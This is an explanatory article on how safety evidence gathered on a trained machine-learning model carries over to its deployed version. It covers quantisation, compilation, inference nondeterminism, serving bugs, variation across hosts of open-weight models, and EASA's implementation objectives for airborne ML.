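# Traceability from a trained model to its deployed version in a machine-learning safety case

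## What happens to a model between training and use, and what a safety case must show

Traceability from a trained model to its deployed version is the connection that lets safety evidence about the first apply to the second. Developers gather much of their evidence on the trained model, which is the model as it stands when training ends, in the software that trained it. Before anyone uses the model, engineers convert it to another file format, often compress it, compile it for a particular chip and connect it to other programs. As a result, the deployed version can give different outputs from the model that passed the tests. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to account for that difference whenever it relies on the earlier tests. The problem arises for small models inside aircraft and for large language models that companies serve over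 the internet.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 input quantities. The original, built in the Keras training framework, used 32-bit floating-point numbers and met its designer's accuracy limits on 4,288 test samples. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, rebuilt it for an embedded PowerPC processor, still with 32-bit numbers. The two versions' outputs differed by at most 0.0000007, against a tolerance of 0.008. On an Intel server, the team also ran the model in coarser number formats, including two 16-bit floating-point formats. FP16, which has 11 bits of precision, changed the output by at most 0.003 and stayed within the tolerance, but BF16, which has 8, changed it by up to 0.02 and failed. Knowing only that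 the deployed model used 16-bit numbers would therefore not have been enough to predict whether it stayed within the tolerance.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers it uses to multiply and shift its inputs along the way. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Inference means running the model on new input, normally with the weights fixed. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) reason in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that if training and inference are both deterministic, the model's behaviour depends on five things: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs at inference, and the input. The steps after training replace the inference code, and some also alter the weights.

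### Why the model has to move

Between 2020 and 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, studied how neural networks get from development into an aircraft. The resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes the learning environment from the inference environment, each made up of hardware and software. The learning environment has no deadline to meet, but it has to run large volumes of data through the model and compute gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. The inference environment never computes gradients, but it handles live data in real time and is subject to the rules for safety-critical equipment.

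Training and use could share one platform in principle, but Cima and colleagues think this unlikely in practice. Their example is an object detector that processes six 12-megapixel images a second, which needs on the order of ten trillion operations a second. When they wrote, processors that came with certification evidence were too slow for this work. Graphics processors (GPUs) were fast enough, but their makers keep the drivers and internal scheduling secret, so other companies struggle to produce the evidence themselves. This pushes developers towards custom chips, which have their own instruction sets and compilers.

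The hardware used for training and deployment can also differ outside aviation. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) gives autonomous vehicles and small devices such as the Raspberry Pi as examples. Language models may have several inference environments at once. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

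### The steps from training to use

Engineers freeze a trained model by removing the gradient computations and storing the weights as constants, so the model can no longer learn. The weights keep their values, but some operations change behaviour. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, has to be turned off. Batch normalisation, which rescales intermediate values, switches from the statistics of the current batch of examples to stored averages. A team that tests the model before this switch and deploys it afterwards has tested a different function from the one it deploys.

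Export then writes the model to a file that other software can read. A common format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which records the network as a graph of operations together with the weights. The weights normally pass through unaltered, and the risk lies in the operations. A convolution, the basic operation of many vision models, may be translated into the exchange format's version and then into the target software's. Cima and colleagues point out that these versions can differ in how they handle edge cases or in what the same parameter means. Some operations have no counterpart on the target at all, so a conversion that appears automatic can include manual redesign. None of the code generators that Valot and colleagues considered supported the recurrent operation in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt the model by hand in a design tool before generating C code from it. Similarly,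 *AIPC* (2026) reports that Qualcomm's AI runtime supports only a subset of ONNX operations, and that developers often have to replace the others or rewrite the graph.

Graph optimisation rearranges the graph so that it runs faster. ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX files, precomputes the parts that never change, removes redundant operations and merges neighbouring ones. One of its standard merges folds batch normalisation into the convolution before it. Suppose the convolution has weights W and offset b, and the normalisation subtracts a mean μ, divides by √(σ² + ε), multiplies by γ and adds β. The merged convolution then has

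W′ = γW / √(σ² + ε)  and  b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Mathematically, the optimised model computes the same function as before. Its stored weights are different, though, so a comparison of weight files would flag a harmless change, and rounding happens at different points in the calculation. A few optimisations are approximations by design. For one language model, ONNX Runtime's developers report accuracy scores of 87.05 and 87.03 and consider the effect negligible. By default, ONNX Runtime optimises the graph whenever it loads a model and saves the result only if an engineer requests it, so the graph that runs may not exist in any file that anyone has reviewed.

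Quantisation changes a model's numbers by storing or computing them with fewer bits. In the usual scheme, as described by Cima and colleagues, an engineer picks a range from α to β and a number of bits n, which gives a step size s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1). Each number x then becomes the integer Q(x) = round(x/s) − z, where z shifts the zero point. With a range from −1 to 1, eight bits and z = 0, the step is about 0.0078, so a weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 64, which converts back to about 0.502. Any weight or intermediate value can pick up an error like this. When engineers fix the ranges for intermediate values in advance, they choose them by running sample data through the model, and *AIPC* warns of severe accuracy loss if those samples differ from real inputs. The deployed version's behaviour therefore depends partly on this calibration data. Pruning removes weights that contribute little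 and usually retrains the rest, which makes the deployed version even harder to trace back to the original model.

Compilation translates the graph into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler, or a library it relies on, picks one of several implementations of each operation, and that choice determines the order of the additions and the precision of intermediate results. Precision can vary even within the same software. The documentation for PyTorch, another training framework, describes settings under which some GPUs multiply 32-bit matrices in a less precise format or truncate intermediate sums.

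A mismatch in numerical precision caused errors in Anthropic's deployed models. The models computed the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a 16-bit format, BF16, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token therefore disagreed, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the root cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

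Integration adds the software that prepares the compiled model's input and interprets its output. *AIPC* notes that conversion tools may reorder the data arrays, which breaks input code that worked with the original model. For a language model, the software includes prompt templates and guardrails, which filter the model's output. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that guardrails may block or rewrite responses, so the whole system's behaviour can differ substantially from that of the model alone.

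Serving, the last step, adds settings that operators can change at any time, such as the degree of randomness in the output and the rules that determine which model version answers a request. These settings affect what users receive without changing the model file. A model name in a test report does not identify what is running. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* observes that a quantised or compiled model often keeps the name of its original, for example "Llama-3 70B checkpoint", even though its numerical behaviour differs.

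### What the safety case must show

A safety case has a claim at the top, an argument beneath it and evidence at the bottom. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, offer a sample claim: the yearly probability that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument breaks such a claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports the smallest. The case also states its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise. A pile of good test results is therefore insufficient, because the developer still has to explain why the results bear on the system in question. Where the tests ran on the trained model, that explanation has the following form:

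1. The trained model has property P.
2. The deployed version corresponds to the trained model in the respect relevant to P.
3. So the deployed version has P.

Test reports support line 1, and the traceability link supports line 2. Without that link, the conclusion does not follow, however thorough the tests were. In the helicopter example, P can be the requirement that R², a measure of how well the estimates track the true values, is at least 0.83. The trained model scored 0.841. Valot and colleagues calculated that the deployed version would still meet this requirement, the tightest of eight, if no output changed by more than 0.008. An engineer can check line 2 against this limit, and the PowerPC version stayed within it on every test sample. However, the team concede that the test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation.

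The "respect relevant to P" depends on the property. A classifier's scores can shift as long as the same class still scores highest. An unchanged quality score is weak evidence that a language model still refuses dangerous requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that the relation between quality and safety scores changed direction from one model to another. For some other properties, the argument does not work at all. The longest time a model takes to respond depends on the target processor, so no test in the learning environment can establish it.

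Safety engineers also use the word "traceability" for links between requirements and code. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for neural networks, because the function resides in the weights and nobody can tie a requirement to particular lines. They propose tracking requirements, data, software, training process and test results together instead. Those records show how the trained model was produced, whereas the link in line 2 runs from the trained model to its deployed version. Developers can therefore document every training image and still know nothing about what the compiler did to the model.

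EASA and Daedalean introduced the W-shaped development process in 2020. It joins two of the V-shaped processes used in conventional aviation projects, in which engineers work down from requirements to implementation, then back up through verification. In the first V, developers set requirements, prepare data, and train and verify the model. In the second, they implement the model on the target platform and verify the deployed version, which aviation documents call the inference model. Valot and colleagues concentrate on the point where the Vs meet. They place a model description there, which is a complete specification of the operations and weights that does not depend on the training software. The first V supplies line 1 of the argument and the second supplies line 2.

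### Testing the deployed version instead

A developer can rely less on the link between the trained and deployed models by gathering evidence on the deployed version. In conventional avionics, engineers verify on the target unless they can justify relying on results from elsewhere. Cima and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can also work for machine learning. Statistical guarantees about performance on unseen data usually depend on the model's error on known data, the data themselves and the class of models, but not on how the developer arrived at the weights. An engineer can therefore measure the converted model's error on the target hardware and derive the guarantee from that, without first proving that the conversion preserved the trained model's properties. This also reduces the need to trust the training software, which can be large. TensorFlow, one of the main frameworks,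 contained more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021.

Testing the deployed model on its target hardware is slow. Inference hardware is built for a live stream of data, and at six images a second, one unit takes about 46 hours to process a million images. The guarantees must also cover quantised or pruned models, for which suitable mathematics may not be available. Some tests cannot run on the target at all. A platform that cannot compute gradients, for example, cannot run gradient-based searches for inputs that fool the model. A company with three families of chips also has at least three deployed versions to test, and each change to a compiler or a setting adds more.

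Direct testing can also miss faults. Anthropic ordinarily checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, but these did not capture the degradation users reported in August 2025. Anthropic partly attributes this to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss a broken implementation. The company has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

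Cima and colleagues recommend that developers quantise or prune during training where those steps need retraining, so that the model they verify already includes the change. Developers should then assess the remaining transformations and verify on the target any guarantees they cannot carry over from the trained model with enough assurance. Even if developers verify every guarantee on the target, Cima and colleagues recommend comparing the errors of the trained and deployed versions and examining any discrepancy.

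## Why identical weights do not settle the question

A developer who wants test results to carry over can point out that nothing learned has changed. The servers load the same file that training produced, and a matching hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, confirms it. In full, the argument runs:

1. The trained model and the deployed version use the same weights.
2. The weights determine the model's function, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs.
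3. The function determines how the system behaves in use.
4. So evidence about the trained model holds for the deployed version.

The argument that identical weights are enough has real force, because whatever a model has learned is in its weights, while the code around them is mostly generic. The same serving program can run a model that refuses dangerous requests or a model that answers them. Gariel and colleagues, who trained a network to spot other aircraft, consider the weights at least as important as the code that processes them.

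Two identical machines that load the same weights should produce exactly the same outputs if their code, libraries, settings and inputs also match. In a small demonstration in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and returned the same bits every time. The company adds that another GPU or software version may return a different value. A spare unit of the same flight computer, processing one image at a time, could meet these conditions, but a model that has moved from a training cluster to a different chip does not.

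### Are the weights the same?

The deployed weights are often not identical to the trained weights, because quantisation and pruning alter them. Someone outside the company that ran the safety tests may make these changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that most AI labs that publish their weights leave quantisation and format conversion to the community and to hosting companies.

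Models with different weights can compute the same function, as when an optimiser folds a normalisation into the layer before it. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by 2, and the normalisation subtracts 4 and divides by 2. The merged layer multiplies by 1 and subtracts 2. For an input of 5, both versions give 3, but the stored weight has changed from 2 to 1, so the file's hash has changed too.

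Quantisation and pruning change the function a model computes, and comparing the two files does not show by how much. Gariel and colleagues therefore want developers either to measure performance again on the deployed version after such steps or to verify that the two functions differ by no more than an acceptable amount.

### Do the weights fix the function?

On paper they do, once the network's structure is given. A computer, however, rounds after almost every operation, so its result also depends on the order in which it works. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, roughly seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Now add the same three numbers in two ways:

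- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999. The format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, usually by a very small amount. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, using a high-precision format. It got 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A neural network adds thousands of products to compute each intermediate value, and its weight file does not record the order in which to add them.

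Order is only one of the things missing from the file. According to Valot and colleagues, two implementations can agree bit for bit only if a specification fixes the number format, the sequence of elementary operations, the approximations used for functions such as the exponential, and the hardware unit that performs each operation. Many processors, for example, have a fused multiply-add unit, which computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate steps, it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02, and the answer is 0. The fused unit subtracts before it rounds and gets 0.0001. The compiler may decide whether a program uses the fused unit. Valot and colleagues consider it possible to reverse-engineer a training framework and reproduce its arithmetic exactly, but this would take a great deal of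 work, and the result would hold for only one version of the framework.

The two versions of the 32-bit helicopter weight estimator had identical weights and differed only by negligible rounding error. The team knew this because they had run both versions on the same test samples. An argument that identical weights fix the function up to negligible rounding error therefore relies on such a comparison for its evidence, since the weights only give a reason to expect the versions to agree.

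### How a rounding error changes an answer

Small numerical errors can grow in a language model. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is zero, the software picks the token with the highest score. Between 16 and 32, the BF16 number format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a score of 20.18 rounds to 20.125 and a score of 20.19 rounds to 20.25. Rounding has turned an earlier error of 0.01 into a difference of 0.125, which may be enough to change which token has the highest score. The chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so a different choice changes the input to every later step.

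Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference doesn't show that some answers were worse.

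In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then repeated them on a server that was also handling other requests. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

The weights, prompt and settings were constant in both experiments, but the batch varied. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel. When a batch is large, a kernel can give each sum to one processor core. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide a sum of 1,000 terms among four cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that the results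 of operations in a language model's forward pass do not depend on the order in which cores finish, although this is a common explanation for the variation. The server would repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users cannot control who else is sending requests, so the results look random to them.

If a safety team tests prompts one at a time but the deployed model will run in large batches, the arithmetic differs even though the files are the same. How much this matters depends on the claim. A refusal rate over thousands of prompts may barely change, since individual responses can change in either direction. A claim that the model never gives a certain answer to a certain prompt is much weaker if it is based on a single run.

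Training also provides evidence, because developers often use one program to generate a model's answers and another to update its weights. Both programs hold the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems this way without correcting for the mismatch, its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree bit for bit. This is close to the comparison a safety case needs, because the training and inference software differed while the weights were the same. It probably overstates the danger for a finished model, though, because training feeds each error into the next update, while deployment normally leaves the weights unchanged.

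Serving software can also contain bugs unrelated to rounding noise. Anthropic traced the complaints of August and September 2025 to three faults, two of which affected how its Claude models chose tokens. On 25 August, engineers deployed a misconfiguration to the company's TPU servers, and a speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

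The other token fault was in the shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Its effects varied with which operations ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Both faults were in the serving software, so comparing weight files would not have revealed either one.

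### Making the outputs repeatable

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each token's numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. The hardest operation to make batch-invariant was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software divides that work according to the number of cores it needs to fill, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four blocks of 250. The new kernel fixes the block size and varies the number of blocks, giving three of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

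Other developers adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, built on the new kernels. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the slowdown. In a test by Gond and colleagues, only one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, but the batch-invariant kernels slowed all 11, and total speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks before releasing them. If a token doesn't match, the program returns to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests never have a mismatch, and operators can skip the check for requests that don't need repeatable output.

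*CoRun* (2026) pads batches with filler to keep their shape constant, because most optimised kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch shape is the same. Batch-invariant kernels cut serving speed by up to 74% in the paper's tests.

Even perfect kernels do not guarantee repeatable output, according to *Vosti* (2026). A serving program may split a long prompt into pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or discard and recompute them. If these choices change what reaches the kernels, the output can vary, so the whole serving program has to be deterministic.

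A developer can make both the test system and the production system deterministic and still have two different functions. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with pairs of implementations that each repeat their own outputs perfectly but disagree with each other. Determinism does make the two systems easier to compare, because if neither varies from run to run, any mismatch between them is a real difference.

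### Does the function fix the behaviour?

Two systems that compute the same function from tokens to scores may still feed it different tokens or use the scores differently. The clearest case involves Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the model on vLLM, an open-source serving program, using Moonshot's own test of about 4,000 requests. The test counts the model's tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program such as a search, and how many of them are valid.

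| System | Tool calls made | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the template fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The engineer found three causes. The first was in the prompt template, which turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads. vLLM silently dropped an option that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn, so the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The second was that vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's raw code into the prompt. The third was that vLLM's parser crashed and discarded the whole call when the model labelled it "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". Moonshot repaired the template and the configuration of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the number of valid calls rose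 more than fourfold without retraining.

The 318 invalid calls that remained are more relevant to safety. In some of them, the model called tools not offered in the request. Moonshot prevents this in its own service with a component it calls the "Enforcer", which allows only tokens that fit the tools on offer. The vLLM set-up had no equivalent. Testing Kimi K2 through the official service therefore tests the model and the Enforcer together. A conclusion from such a test that the model uses only permitted tools would not hold for another company that runs the same weights without the Enforcer.

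Sampling settings can cause similar trouble. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company traced a significant portion of users' complaints about odd benchmark scores for a later Kimi model to wrong settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. (Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to that figure.) Its newer test suite for hosts first checks that the host enforces such settings and runs the benchmarks only if it does. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

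Anthropic's remaining fault was in routing, which decides which server answers a request. From 5 August 2025, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much higher share of their requests misrouted than the average. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, the share of requests misrouted stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic does not say whether the two groups of servers held different weights. Even if every server had been running the intended weights, users would still have received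 answers from the wrong configuration.

### One model at many hosts

Open-weight models let us compare these effects across hosts, because many companies serve what is nominally the same model. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics contest 32 times at each host, in a comparison discussed by Willison. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI.

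CompactifAI sells compressed models, so its weights had probably changed. Azure's problem came from an old version of vLLM, which ignored the setting for high reasoning effort and ran everything at medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) has since improved the method by running its own reference deployment from the official weights. It repeats each test several times and counts a host as equal to the reference if the result falls within the 95% confidence interval. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, because they parse and format the calls differently. For another open model, GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest limits cut off responses before the model had finished reasoning, and on hard questions they scored no more than half as high as the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro,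 however, matched the reference.

Results also go out of date. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts with scores from 78% to 104% of the reference. Amazon scored highest. It had been at the bottom of the mathematics chart on 20 August 2025, though the two comparisons used different tests.

In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measured whether each host made tool calls on the same requests as the official service. It used the F1 score, which combines missed and superfluous calls into one figure. As a baseline, Moonshot also compared repeated runs of the official service with each other. For one version of Kimi K2, these runs scored only 84% on average, because sampling is random. Moonshot therefore accepted any host above 80%. Two hosts fell short, Groq at 69.5% and Nebius at 50.6%.

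Hosts may quantise the model, so a low score in these comparisons does not by itself show whether the weights or the rest of the deployment caused it. The Azure and vLLM cases are more informative because engineers found the causes. The tests also mostly measure ability rather than safety. One exception is a personal blog post, ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, which reports differences, sometimes of 10 percentage points or more, in security evaluations of the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

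### What a matching hash still contributes

Identical weights are not necessary for safety evidence to carry over, because a merged layer has different weights but computes the same function. They are also not sufficient, as Kimi K2 on vLLM shows. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists 20 details of its reference deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The identity of the weights is one of them, and the others include the GPUs, the software versions, the number format of stored intermediate results, the parsers and the temperature.

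If the file that the safety team evaluated and the file on the server have the same hash, they are, for practical purposes, certain to contain the same bytes. The operator has not substituted a fine-tuned or quantised copy, and the transfer did not corrupt the file. But the match applies only to the files as they were when hashed, and it does not cover changes made once the server loads the model. ONNX Runtime, for instance, may rewrite the graph in memory.

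Matching weights also help narrow down the cause when behaviour differs, because it must then lie in the code, hardware, settings or inputs. The engineer working on Kimi K2 knew which published version he had loaded, so he could concentrate on prompts and parsers. A mismatch proves only that something changed, and developers have to compare outputs to learn whether the change is harmless.

Developers can also hash the tokenizer, the prompt template and the serving software package. Each match rules out another difference between the tested and deployed systems. However, file hashes cannot control which batch a request will be in or guarantee that it reaches the right server.

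## What standards and laws require of the link

Aviation has the most explicit guidance on what a developer must show beyond a matching file. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Twelve of its objectives, IMP-01 to IMP-12, deal with the path from the end of training to a verified deployed version. Most include an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current view of how an applicant could meet the objective.

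These objectives are not law. EASA describes them as a first usable set rather than definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA can apply them to an individual project by referring to them in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a particular issue between the agency and an applicant. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA has already done this for the first AI applications from aircraft and equipment makers. The agency can also write a special condition, an extra requirement for features not foreseen when the existing rules were written. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* responds to proposals from certification projects to embed a neural network.

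### What applicants must do between training and target

When training ends, the applicant writes a description of the resulting model and, under IMP-02, should check that this description is valid. Under IMP-01, the applicant should state the requirements that the implementation has to meet, including the expected performance on the test data, the memory and processing time available, and the tolerances for comparing the deployed version's outputs with the trained model's. EASA gives no figure for the tolerances, so each applicant has to derive and justify its own. Because implementation starts with these requirements, the tolerances should be set before anyone compares outputs.

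Engineers often add requirements as they work, such as a limit on the range of an intermediate value. Under IMP-03, they must pass these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Otherwise, a seemingly minor decision about the conversion could invalidate an assumption in the safety assessment.

Under IMP-04, applicants should identify every conversion and optimisation step after training, validate its effect on the model's behaviour and performance, and identify the software tools and hardware that carry it out. They should also record any assumptions and limitations, such as a converter supporting only some versions of an operation.

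EASA treats conversions and optimisations slightly differently. For a conversion, such as freezing the weights or changing the file format, the applicant confirms that it expects no effect on behaviour. For an optimisation, the applicant confirms the same but takes the tolerances into account. Read strictly, this would leave no room for small differences after a file conversion, but a later objective, IMP-06, applies the tolerances to every step.

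An optimisation that changes the model's behaviour or performance has to go back to the learning process, so that the verification of the trained model covers it. EASA lists two optimisations that can stay in the implementation phase: the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, and the use of Winograd algorithms, which compute convolutions with fewer multiplications. Since a coarser number format nearly always changes some outputs, the most sensible reading is that the choice of arithmetic can stay in the implementation phase if those changes are within the tolerance. In the helicopter example, FP16 stayed within the tolerance, so the team could treat it as an implementation choice. BF16 did not, so it would have to go back to the learning process, where the team could retrain the model or verify the coarser version from the start.

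The last step turns the model into software or hardware on the target. IMP-05 relies mostly on existing aviation guidance for this step. That guidance covers several kinds of chip, including custom ones, but not the peculiarities of GPUs, whose parts can interfere with one another in complex ways and whose internal scheduling may vary from run to run. EASA concludes that GPUs need their own guidance. An applicant who wants to use a GPU in flight therefore has a harder task than one who converts the same model for a conventional processor.

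### Which properties must survive

IMP-06 is the closest EASA comes to stating the link as a single requirement. The applicant should verify that no transformation has "adversely altered the defined model properties". The deployed version may therefore differ from the trained model, provided that no property on the applicant's list gets worse than the tolerances allow. For example, if an applicant lists the average error but not the largest error, a conversion that ruins one estimate in 10,000 could leave the average almost unchanged and pass.

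EASA mentions three ways to show that the properties have survived: analysing the implementation, running the same test data and getting the same results, and using formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of sampling it. The means of compliance for IMP-06 is more demanding than this list suggests, because EASA expects applicants to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods. But EASA acknowledges in its guidance on robustness that formal methods currently seem limited to local evaluations. A proof might therefore cover small changes around one image but not every image the aircraft could encounter. Applicants will probably have to combine such proofs with tests for some time.

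Under IMP-07, the applicant should identify how the hardware and software used for training differ from those used to verify the deployed version, and assess whether the differences could affect the model. EASA gives the mathematical libraries and the machine-learning framework as examples.

Objective IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the deployed version on the target platform. Developers can therefore either analyse the differences between platforms or do all the verification on the target. A team that measures accuracy on the flight computer but tests robustness on a desktop machine must still do the analysis. The exemption covers only IMP-07, so an exempt team still has to identify its transformations and show that they preserved the listed properties.

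EASA also wants applicants to repeat much of the testing after implementation:

- **Performance (IMP-08).** The applicant runs the test data through the deployed version, explains any divergence in the metrics from those for the trained model, and passes the result to the safety assessment.
- **Stability (IMP-09).** The applicant tests how the deployed version responds to small disturbances in its input, such as sensor noise, across all the conditions in which it should operate.
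- **Robustness (IMP-10).** The applicant tests adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera system, and inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Each of these objectives has a counterpart for the trained model, so an applicant has two sets of results to compare, but the sets do not match exactly. For the trained model's robustness, EASA suggests adversarial test cases, which are inputs chosen to provoke a failure even though no requirement mentions them. The means of compliance for IMP-10 does not list them, so an applicant who followed the text literally could run them only on the trained model. The results would then apply to the aircraft only through the traceability link. Comparing the two models on ordinary test data would be weak support for applying them, because adversarial inputs are often the ones where a tiny numerical change matters most.

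Under IMP-11, the applicant should then test the model and its data processing against the requirements in at least two settings: on the target platform, and inside the larger subsystem with realistic connections to the sensors. These tests can catch faults that a comparison of the two models would miss, such as a camera driver that delivers the colours in the wrong order. Under IMP-12, the applicant should then confirm that the verification is complete.

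### Moving an approved model to another chip

EASA sets out which objectives apply again when an applicant reuses an approved model. If the model moves to a new inference platform, all the objectives from IMP-01 to IMP-11 apply again. The applicant can keep the earlier evidence for the learning objectives because the training has not changed, but has to establish the link again for the new platform, even if the weights are identical.

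If a developer moves to a newer version of the training framework, both the learning and the implementation objectives apply again. If the model is used at a new airport, the hardware may stay the same, but ten of those eleven implementation objectives still apply, and only the requirements in IMP-01 can remain unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude more generally that an earlier certification does not automatically carry over when the platform or the development environment changes.

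The link is harder to establish for bought-in models. EASA distinguishes models that the buyer still has to convert from finished libraries already verified on some target. A buyer of a finished library can skip IMP-01 to IMP-05 and most verification of the trained model, but must still meet IMP-06 by showing that the transformations preserved the model's properties. The buyer may never have seen the trained model, and the seller's records may be the only evidence of what it could do. Thorough testing of the library on the buyer's own target avoids part of this problem, but it cannot show what changed during the seller's conversion.

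### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

EASA has started to turn the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). The notice's full title, reproduced in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also lists acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, which applicants use to plan certification projects.

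The notice sets out a general framework. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the first notice as a proposal. Applicants are meant to use the Concept Paper until formal rules or means of compliance exist, so the IMP objectives remain a reasonable basis for a project, although their wording could change in the final rules.

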